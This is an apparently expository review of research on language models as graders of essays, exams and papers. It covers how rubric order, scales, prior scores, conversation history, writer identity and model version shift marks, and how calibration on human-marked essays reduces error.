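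The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a model grades several in one prompt. Moving a criterion changed Qwen3.5-9B's average score for the human-written stories by up to 0.77 points on a five-point scale. This is a fault, because the order doesn't change what any criterion means.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the levels had almost no effect, and writing the rubric as continuous prose made the bias somewhat stronger. Averaging scores over different orders worked better, though some judges with little bias gained nothing. With three orders, Xu and colleagues got 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that they got with ten.

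The other three datasets in that study contain text written by models, as do all the datasets in two related studies of scoring scales. Results from these datasets may not apply to student work. But the studies changed the rubric, so there is no obvious reason why marks for human documents would be unaffected.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reversed or shuffled the rubric's levels, or replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. Of 2,780 responses, GPT-4o gave a different score to 23.6% when the rubric ran from 5 down to 1, 18.2% with letter grades and 16.5% with Roman numerals. With the reversed rubric, the changed scores moved by 1.2 points on average, so most moved by a single level. Reversing the rubric changed 46.2% of the scores given by Qwen3-8B, a small model.

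These percentages include run-to-run variation, because Li and colleagues did not measure it separately. Some changes improved the scores. For example, reversing the list raised the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores from 0.57 to 0.58 on the same responses. The usual order is a convention and may not give the best marks.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the researchers reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted each reversed score $s$ back to the usual scale with $6 - s$ and checked whether the result matched the original score. They also repeated the original prompt to measure run-to-run variation. The table shows the results for three of the seven judges on summaries of news articles.

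| Identical scores (%) | Same prompt repeated | Scale reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2 | 81.9 |

Reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset. It affected Gemma-4-31B more than GPT-5.4, although the two look equally reliable with the scale reversed. Gemma almost always repeated its scores when the scale was unchanged, so most of its changes came from the reversal. Most of GPT-5.4's changes would have happened without it, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

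A scale on which 1 is the best mark is usable, and German schools have one. Reversing the numbers doesn't change the description of each level, so the standard stays the same, and placing the same work at a different level is an error. The error may be understandable, because high numbers mean good work in most texts, and a person used to that could make it too. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores from both directions, which improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount.

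The output format seems to matter less than the scale. In the exam study, Habibullah and colleagues forced the model to produce valid JSON instead of just asking for it, and no score changed. Their program could also repair badly formed answers, which may be why they avoided the problem Mehta had with Phi-4.

### Whether a good prompt works elsewhere

A university could test several prompts and keep the best. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, studied whether that choice would carry over to another model or institution. They collected 761 psychology assignments, with their official marks out of 100, from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. They wrote 27 prompts by combining three options for each of three parts:

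- The rubric was absent, a short list of grade boundaries, or the university's full text.
- The prompt gave no information about past marks, stated what share of earlier work fell into each grade band, or added a warning that language models tend to avoid very high and very low marks.
- The model had to give a mark directly, consider each criterion first, or choose a grade band before the exact mark.

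Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 marked a sample of 153 assignments under each of 27 prompts. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human mark, so large misses count heavily. Errors ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points for Gemini, 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude and 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT-5.4. For comparison, giving all 761 assignments the average mark would produce an error of about 10 points. The table shows how a model performs with the prompt that was best for another.

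| Error in marks out of 100 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best prompt | 10.45 | 9.28 | 8.78 |
| Gemini's best prompt | 10.89 | 8.58 | 8.93 |
| GPT-5.4's best prompt | 11.50 | 9.43 | 8.76 |

No prompt was best for every model, and the choice of prompt mattered more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4's best prompt was the second worst of the 27 for Claude, but Claude's best prompt was the second best for GPT-5.4, only 0.02 marks behind the top one. Someone using GPT-5.4 could have chosen almost any of the prompts and got similar results, while Gemini's results depended much more on the choice.

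None of the three best prompts included the full rubric. Including it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and made almost no difference to the other two models. The warning against extreme marks did not improve any of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

Telling the models how earlier marks were distributed reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark. It had no such benefit for GPT-5.4 and lowered its marks by 0.9 on average. Markers at these universities may only give certain marks, which between 60 and 69 are 62, 65 and 68, so a fall of 0.9 is equivalent to three assignments in ten dropping one step. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain this fall. When GPT-5.4 marked the same assignments five times with the same prompt, its marks had a standard deviation of 0.73, and such differences mostly cancel in an average over many assignments.

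Telling the model that 9% of earlier students received a First, the top class of degree, arguably also changes the grading standard. Marks could then depend partly on how many Firsts the model should give, rather than only on the quality of the work, as under a rubric. Some universities may want that, but a student could reasonably object to losing marks because of how others had done.

The evidence on differences between universities is weaker. Each model's best prompt over the whole sample was also its best at a given university in only two of nine combinations of model and university, and in one it ranked 18th. For example, Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge had the full one. However, these comparisons used only 27 assignments from Cambridge, 87 from Manchester Metropolitan and 32 from Nottingham. GPT-5.4's results were so similar across the 27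 prompts that chance would have changed their order even if the universities had been identical. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in which prompt was best at each university may reflect chance. Their results show that a few dozen marked assignments are too few to choose reliably among 27 prompts.

In a larger test by Habibullah and colleagues, removing the model solution cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's average error by about three points on a computer vision exam but slightly increased it on a machine learning exam. Both exams came from the same university, and with 570 and 1,038 students, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

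## How material around a document changes its grade

Besides the instructions and the document, a grader may see sample answers, an earlier score, other students' work or the writer's name. An LLM grader receives this material in its prompt, and any of it can change the mark. Some of the material helps a grader apply the right standard, but a fair grader would ignore the rest.

### What a fair grader may use

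Testing organisations made rules about this for human markers long before LLMs existed. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) sets out the rules of ETS, an American testing organisation. Markers train on benchmarks, which are sample answers typical of each score level. They should not see another marker's score or the test taker's name, sex, race or school. They also read the answers in scrambled order, because people tend to compare an answer with the ones just before it. An average answer can get too low a mark if it follows several very good ones.

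Benchmarks, or graded example scripts, are meant to change a grader's marks, and they can change an LLM's a great deal. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), adding them to the prompt cut a committee of models' average error on 55 physics essays from 13.42 to 3.16. Without the examples, the models had marked too severely. But the examples did not help the models tell better essays from worse ones. The rank correlation with human marks was 0.09 without examples and 0.03 with them, and a grader that gave every essay a typical mark would do about as well. The human marks were also unreliable at ranking these essays, so no grader could have matched their order closely.

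An earlier mark is a harder case because it usually contains evidence about the work. The main reason to hide it is that a second mark is a useful check only if the marker reaches it independently. Suppose one marker gives an essay 8 out of 20, a second would independently give it 14, and a third steps in whenever two marks differ by more than four. If the second marker sees the 8 and moves halfway towards it, the marks are 8 and 11, and the third marker is not called in. According to ETS's *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring*, raters cannot see the earlier scores of resubmitted work.

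### A random earlier score

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The estimates were around 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and around 45% when it stopped at 65.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in eight LLM judges. The judges scored answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

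- In the baseline condition, the prompt contained the task, the answer and the rubric.
- In the revision condition, it also stated that the answer was a revision.
- In the anchored condition, it stated that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score".

A computer drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always below the threshold. Each judge scored all 20 answers 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures.

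The difference between the baseline and anchored conditions must come from the added text. The same 20 answers appeared in every condition, and the prior scores were unrelated to their quality, so weak work cannot explain why low grades followed low prior scores, as it often does in ordinary marking records. With so many repeats, run-to-run variation is also unlikely to explain the larger shifts.

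| Anchored compared with baseline | Change in average score (0 to 5) | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average shift was about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one mark out of 20. Only Llama-3.1-8B's shift in score was clearly compatible with no effect, and the two increases in acceptance could also be due to chance. A model's size did not predict its sensitivity well.

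The prior score may not have caused the whole shift, since the anchored prompt also contained the revision notice and the attempt number. In a closer look at one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with all three additions. No condition included the attempt number without a prior score, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

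The judges did not know that the earlier scores were random, so it might seem reasonable for them to treat a poor score as evidence and lower their marks, but they should then do so more after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. For the creative writing, the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to each possible score were almost the same in both cases. For a summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. A warning to disregard the earlier evaluation removed this dependence, yet the average score still fell by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the warning.

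GPT-5.2 wrote the answers, but the effect probably carries over to human essays, as with the changes to scoring scales. Essays are also more like creative writing, factual answers and summaries, where the average shift was between −0.28 and −0.34, than code review, where it was only −0.05. The size of the shift is much less certain to carry over, because each type of task had only five answers, all of moderate to good quality, and none of the eight judges is among today's strongest models. The experiment also tested only low prior scores, so it cannot show whether a high one would raise a mark.

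A second experiment is closer to double marking. It used 441 items from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns against its rules, each labelled by a person. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors when it was not shown the wrong label, but only 25 when the prompt included that label as an earlier evaluation. For the other 219 items, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label. It had labelled 167 of these correctly without it, and switched to the wrong label in 17 of those cases. The warning did help here, and accuracy was the same with and without the wrong label. Showing a second marker the first mark therefore risks leaving more of the first marker's errors uncorrected.

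### When a supplied score changes the reasons

A teacher can read a grader's written reasons and judge whether they support the mark, which may offer some protection. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested whether a supplied score changes the reasons too. They used 98 health research papers that a British university had assessed internally in the style of the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that rates research from 1 to 4 stars. Two to four specialists had reviewed each paper, and the rounded average of their scores served as the reference score.

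The models reviewed each paper with and without a supplied score. The prompt described the score as the output of a specialised model and instructed the reviewer to start from it and depart from it only for substantial evidence. A model that moved towards the score was therefore partly following instructions, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues never asked their judges to use the prior score.

When the supplied score was the specialists' own, Llama-3.1-405B's agreement with them rose from 63.9% to 84.4%. This rise is unsurprising, since the prompt contained the right answer. Given the same prompt, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 49.0% to 55.1%. In a separate test, the researchers gave the smaller model each possible score from 1 to 4 for every paper, and its final score matched the supplied one 32% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model did not simply copy, but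 a model that ignored the supplied score completely would still match it 25% of the time, because one of the four scores would always be the one it was going to give anyway.

Llama-3.1-8B's written reasons changed along with its scores. An automatic classifier labelled each sentence as describing a strength or a weakness, among other things. When the supplied score corrected a mark that had been too low, the balance between the two shifted towards strengths by a median of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points when the mark stayed too low. When the supplied score corrected a mark that had been too high, sentences about novelty or world-leading work became less common, but they became slightly more common when the mark stayed too high.

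The supplied score did not cause all of this. Across three temperature settings, Llama-3.1-8B scored 144 reviews correctly without help, but got 51 of them wrong when the prompt contained the correct score. A pull towards that score cannot explain these errors, so they must come from run-to-run variation or from the other added text. Some of the corrections probably do too. Llama-3.1-405B was much steadier, with 16 new errors among 188 reviews, but most of the analysis of reasons used the smaller model.

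A review could also reach the specialists' score and still miss most of their criticisms. Preiss and Yang had another model check how well the reviews covered the specialists' points, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Coverage of the strengths was 0.76 where guidance had raised a low score to the right level, but coverage of the weaknesses was only 0.24 where it had lowered a high one. If the prompt included a score, reasons that fit the review's score are weak evidence that the score is right.

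### Earlier work in the same conversation

When someone uploads essays one after another to the same chat, each essay and its grade become part of the context for the next. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects grades, using 50 reports from a graduate software engineering course in which students had summarised and criticised a research paper. They had Grok 4.1 Fast grade the reports separately, then in a single sequence ordered alphabetically by file name, and then in reverse order. They ran each version three times at temperature zero and averaged the grades.

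Grades from both sequences differed significantly from those given in separate grading (p < 0.001 for each). The overall level of grades did not differ significantly between the two sequences, so having a history seems to have affected severity more than its order did. The paper does not report how large the shift was.

The students' relative positions changed too. Zhou and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the differences between students are the same in both sets of grades, even if every grade shifts by the same amount.

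| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate grading and alphabetical order | 0.374 |
| Separate grading and reverse order | 0.511 |
| Alphabetical and reverse order | 0.532 |

Run-to-run variation probably does not explain correlations this low. When Grok graded all 180 of the course's reports separately several times, the lowest correlation between two runs was 0.67, and averages of three runs should agree better than single runs. The comparison is imperfect because the separate grading covered more reports and the researchers do not say how well repeats of the same sequence agreed.

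They also conclude that histories moved the grades away from human judgement, but the evidence is thin. They checked how many reports with low human grades were also in the model's bottom 20%. The figures were 41.67% for separate grading and 33.33% and 25.00% for the two sequences, or five, four and three reports out of 12.

A history contains other students' work as well as the model's own earlier grades, and the experiment does not show which caused the change. Neither should affect a mark given against fixed criteria. Zhou and colleagues advise teachers to start a fresh session for each batch, but the reports within a batch would still share a history, so their results support starting one for each report instead.

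### The writer's identity

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), published by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, states that fairness requires markers to apply criteria consistently regardless of who the candidate is. LLM graders do not always do this. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of LLMs in education, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical student writing different scores depending on the race, social class or schooling in the student's profile.

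The largest tests of this kind concern research papers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, attributing each paper in turn to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Most ratings did not change. For papers that the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the same rating in 67% of comparisons, a higher rating under the highly ranked university in 25%, and a higher rating under the lower-ranked one in 7%. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same rating in 97%.

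The researchers also averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. On this finer measure, Llama favoured the highly ranked university in 57% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 28%. They call this a hidden bias. It may also be small, because they counted a difference of 0.01 as a preference after rounding the averages to two decimal places. As with a rewording, a slight shift in probabilities would change the final rating only when the choice between ratings was already close.

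Such shifts can still affect decisions. Of 126 papers that the conference had rejected, QwQ-32B moved 21.4% above the acceptance threshold when the author was at a highly ranked university and 17.5% when the author was at a lower-ranked one, a difference of about five papers. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found a similar preference in GPT-4o mini, which gave papers from less prestigious universities lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences.

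Whether a name is relevant depends on the task. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a language model that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed a business model shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. An experienced investor's support may be evidence about a business, but it is irrelevant if the task is to assess the business model on its own merits. A university's reputation adds little evidence about a paper that the reviewer can read in full.

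Information about a student can also be suitable for feedback but not for marking. A teacher might explain a grammatical error differently to someone who is still learning English. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on the same 600 school essays with different descriptions of the student. When the description mentioned race, language learning or a disability, the comments often contained more praise and less substantial criticism. The study did not examine marks, but a student who receives less criticism for the same essay gets less help improving it.

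### Features of the answer that should not count

The document itself can contain features unrelated to the skill being tested. In older automated systems, students could sometimes raise their scores just by writing more. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested whether a newer system had the same weakness. The system scores short answers about handling situations at work or in a study group, and is meant to assess skills such as collaboration, not writing. GPT-5-series models identify relevant features in an answer, and a separate statistical formula, fitted to human ratings, turns these into a score from 1 to 5.

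The researchers altered 545 student answers and scored them again.

| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| The whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 |
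| Answer to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding did not raise scores, and repeating the answer lowered them slightly. In an earlier study of a system without an LLM, repetition raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. The stock sentence raised scores a little, which may be fair because it adds some relevant content. Spelling errors had little effect until the text was barely readable. Rewriting the answers for a reading level of about grade 5 instead of grade 10 lowered the average score by only 0.11.

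The low scores for off-topic answers are a good sign, because relevance should count. Still, many scored above the minimum, and only 35% of those about a different skill received a 1.

These results are good evidence against the claim that LLM graders are fragile in general. But they come from a single system, designed and trained to ignore writing quality, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The unchanged average of 3.1 also does not show how many of the 545 answers received a different score.

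A general-purpose model with a written instruction may do worse. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) told two open models to grade only the content of answers and not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English. They then changed the style of 20 essays while trying to keep the content the same.

| Average loss on essays (scale of 1 to 10) | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
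|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same changes had little effect on grades for mathematics and programming answers, where a model can check the result whatever the style. In an essay, style and content are harder to separate. Turning a formal argument into slang may remove qualifications or weaken links between points, and the researchers report no independent check that the rewritten essays were equally good. That could explain part of the drop in grades for informal language, but it is less likely to explain the drop for a few spelling mistakes.

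The two studies differ in their models, tasks and kinds of rewriting, so comparing them cannot show which difference made Walsh and Ivan's system more robust. One clear advantage of their system over a bare instruction is that human ratings determined how much each feature counts.

A submitted document is part of the prompt, so text inside it can also influence the grader in ways unrelated to the work's quality.

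## LLM graders compared with human graders, and what follows for decisions

People's judgements also depend on wording. Survey researchers have long known that the phrasing of a question and the order of the answer options can change what people say. An LLM grader's sensitivity to its prompt is therefore a reason to prefer a human grader only if human grades change less under the same changes to the instructions.

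### The same changes for people and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this on two labelling tasks, judging how offensive a text was and judging which emotion it conveyed. For each task, they chose a basic instruction and nine variants. Ten crowd workers in the United States labelled each text under each instruction, and no worker saw more than one version of the same task. Five open models labelled each text 100 times per instruction.

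| Did people's answers change significantly? | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in a different order | Yes | No |
| Different labels or a different scale | Yes | Yes |
| Misspelt labels | No | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | No | No |
| One conjunction replaced | No | No |
| Definitions added | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| "Be careful with your answer" | No | Yes |

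Two of the offensiveness variants changed the labels. One emotion variant, which asked for an explanation, had no significant effect. In total, 8 of the 18 comparisons were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

Some of these changes were unavoidable or reasonable. Answers will be distributed differently if people rate offensiveness from 1 to 7 instead of choosing one of five phrases, and a definition can set a different standard. Reversing the list of labels is the clearest case of unwanted sensitivity, because the task and the labels stayed the same.

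The models also reacted most strongly to new labels. Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than the models with typing errors and changes of order. The difference can only be one of degree, since both kinds of change affected people in one of the two tasks.

To measure the size of each change, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of answers that chose label $k$ under two instructions, and $M_k$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

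$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average for people may reflect small samples rather than less steady judgment, because each human distribution came from only ten answers, and two groups of ten would differ noticeably even with identical instructions.

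The variation around these averages is more informative, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Every variant produced about the same divergence in people, as one would expect if most of it were chance, while some variants affected the models much more than others. This suggests that people were steadier than these models. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was also the most robust, so the gap may be smaller for the best current models.

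Webson, Loo and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, found that people reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and could still do the task well. The models that learned a task despite a remark about bonito flakes were therefore doing something people also do.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared their own labels with those of 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and the models labelled the same 100 texts per study using the same written rules. Every model except an older, weaker one agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

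Models also tended to disagree with one another about the same texts that people disagreed about, and clearer rules increased agreement within both groups. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model is therefore not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one human label. This seems right, although GPT-5.5 helped draft the rules, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

In an older comparison on essays, human scores were more reliable overall than model scores. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two trained raters and seven models score 120 pieces of writing by 30 learners of Chinese. Combining human and model scores improved reliability. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

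### An audit of severity

Two graders can agree about which essays are better and still give very different marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined this in 12 models, using 2,377 essays and about 110,000 calls, at a cost of roughly $460. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting data, but put the protocol in a public archive only afterwards.

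The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. An ENEM essay receives up to 200 points for each of five skills, or 1,000 in total. The other 1,400 essays were in English and came from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked each essay. Every model marked each Portuguese essay three times, and 11 of the models also marked each English essay three times.

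Severity is a grader's tendency to mark lower or higher than a reference. If grader $j$ gives essay $i$ the mark $m_{ij}$ and the human mark is $h_i$, the average difference over $N$ essays is

$$b_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_{ij} - h_i).$$

A negative value means the model graded more strictly than the human graders. The table shows results for six of the 12 models on the Portuguese essays.

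| Model | Average difference from human marks (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated about equally well with the human marks, but their average marks for the same essays differed by 219 points. Correlation does not measure this gap, because subtracting 100 points from every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. Someone who chose a grader by correlation alone would have picked Claude Opus 4.6, which marked 147 points too low on average.

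Whether the models marked too low depends on the human marks, which came from websites that correct practice essays without identifying the markers. If those markers were generous, the models were less strict than they appear. The 219-point gap doesn't depend on the human marks, since it is between two models.

On the English essays, the two human raters' average marks differed by only about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the human raters. The human raters had been trained, whereas the models received only a rubric. If several people took turns as first and second rater, some of their individual differences would also have cancelled out in the averages.

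Run-to-run variation was much smaller than the differences in severity between models. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to zero changed each model's average mark by at most nine points out of 1,000. At 0.7, repeated marking of the same essay accounted for 7.8% of the variance in marks, compared with 16.7% for differences in severity between models. Another 14.3% came from models being unusually strict or lenient towards particular essays.

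The audit included no models from OpenAI or Google and none of today's strongest models. The models also had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason about an essay before marking it. They might mark more or less harshly if used differently.

### Wording, model and version

Sunkavalli had 11 models mark some of the essays again with a reworded rubric, then compared the models' order from strictest to most lenient under the two rubrics. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. Of the 55 pairs of models, about three switched order in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

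Many of the models had similar average scores in English, so their ranking could more easily change. On one set of essays, the averages of nine of the 11 models were within 7% of the score range of each other. The rewording also reduced the gap between the strictest and the most lenient model from 33% of the range to 26%, but the models still differed far more than the two trained people did.

The choice of model, rather than the wording of the rubric, therefore had the largest effect in the audit. There is less evidence on wording, because the audit tested only one paraphrase in each language, and $\tau$ measures how the order changed but not how far each model's marks moved.

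Larger changes to the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Replacing the five separate marks in the Portuguese rubric with one overall mark changed some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, or about 140 points. The "strict" preamble in the computer vision exam had an even larger effect, leading some models to give almost everyone zero. Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning seems much safer than changing its structure or standard.

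A new version of a model can also mark differently with the same prompt.

| Change of version | Change in average mark (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Three of the newer versions were stricter and two were more lenient, so a school could not have predicted whether marks would rise or fall. If it had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years in which students wrote equally well, the average mark would have fallen by 133 points, and the school might have blamed its teaching. A school cannot always keep the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study, before it could mark the English essays.

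### Halo, and predictions that failed

Halo is the tendency of a general impression to influence scores for separate skills. For example, a grader who admires an essay's argument may score its grammar too generously. A correlation between the two scores doesn't prove this, because students who argue well often write good sentences too. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the skill. If a grader's deviations from these predictions rise and fall together across skills, that is a sign of halo.

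When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same English essays, the models had less halo than the people. The first comparison had suggested the opposite, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups. In that comparison, the average correlation between the deviations was 0.26 for the models on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained people on the English ones.

| Correlation between deviations | Models (median) | First rater | Second rater |
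|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the measure depends so much on the essays and which graders the analysis includes. The human raters on set 8 scored 0.26 on this measure when analysed alone and over 0.5 when analysed with the models. There is no good evidence here that models have more halo than people. Asking for each skill's score in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo.

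Two other predictions failed. In one, Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of models, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could have missed smaller effects.

The other failed prediction was that a new version would become stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human graders stayed the same. Agreement also shifted in four of the five version changes. A school that monitored agreement might therefore notice a change, but it would not know whether the marks had become too high or too low.

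Repeated marking did not make the models accurate either. Even after averaging three runs, the best model came closer to a human mark than a second trained person did in only one of the four sets of English essays.

### What a shift does at a pass mark

In this invented example, 1,000 students take an exam marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. There are 20 students at each mark from 40 to 64, another 50 below 40 and 450 above 64, so 250 fail. The table shows what happens when the marks change in three ways.

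| Change in marks | Change in average mark | Passes that become fails | Fails that become passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 2 marks | −2 | 40 | 0 |
| At each mark, half gain 2 and half lose 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone loses 13 marks | −13 | 260 | 0 |

In the first case, nobody's mark changes by more than two, which is less than the difference between many pairs of human markers on one essay. An examiner who looked at all 1,000 marks would see a trivial change, but the 40 students who would have passed with 50 or 51 now fail and might have to retake the exam.

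The second case would be harder to notice because the average and the pass rate stay the same, but half of the 80 students with marks from 48 to 51 get a different result. Rewording a prompt often has this kind of effect, with gains on some items and losses on others. The third case is closer to a change of model or version. A fall of 13 marks out of 100 is about the size of the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and here it would raise the number of failures from 250 to 510.

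Sunkavalli calculated the same kind of error for the ENEM essays, using a pass mark of 600 points. Nova Lite would have failed 56% of all the essays despite human marks high enough to pass. For one English set, the second trained grader's mark determined which essays should pass. By that standard, uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, while the first trained grader wrongly failed 4%.

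### Calibration on human-marked essays

The remedy that Sunkavalli tested is to calibrate the grader on a small set of essays that people have marked:

1. Have people mark a sample of essays from the same exam.
2. Have the model mark them too, with the prompt and version that it will use for the exam.
3. Calculate the model's average difference from the human marks, $b_j$.
4. Subtract $b_j$ from all its later marks, so that a model that marks 100 points too low gets 100 points added.

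This helps because a grader's typical error has two parts. If $b$ is its average difference from the human marks and $s$ is the standard deviation of its remaining errors, then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s^2,$$

where RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the RMSE was 243 points and $b$ was −189, which leaves an $s$ of about 153. Removing the average difference completely would therefore still leave a typical error of 153 points out of 1,000.

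The formula also shows why a small sample is enough. With $n$ human-marked essays, the estimate of $b$ has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so the typical error after calibration is about

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

If $s$ is 159, this gives a typical error of 167 points with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These match the averages that Sunkavalli reports for the 12 models, which had a typical error of 191 before calibration. Using 100 essays instead of 30 reduced the error only slightly, and adding more would not have brought it much below 159. Adjusting the spread of the marks as well as their average reduced the error to 154.

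With 100 calibration essays, the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, while the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. That is a large improvement, but 26% of its decisions still disagreed with the human marks. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the human marks, since each essay had only one set of marks. Even so, Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, and the results support that.

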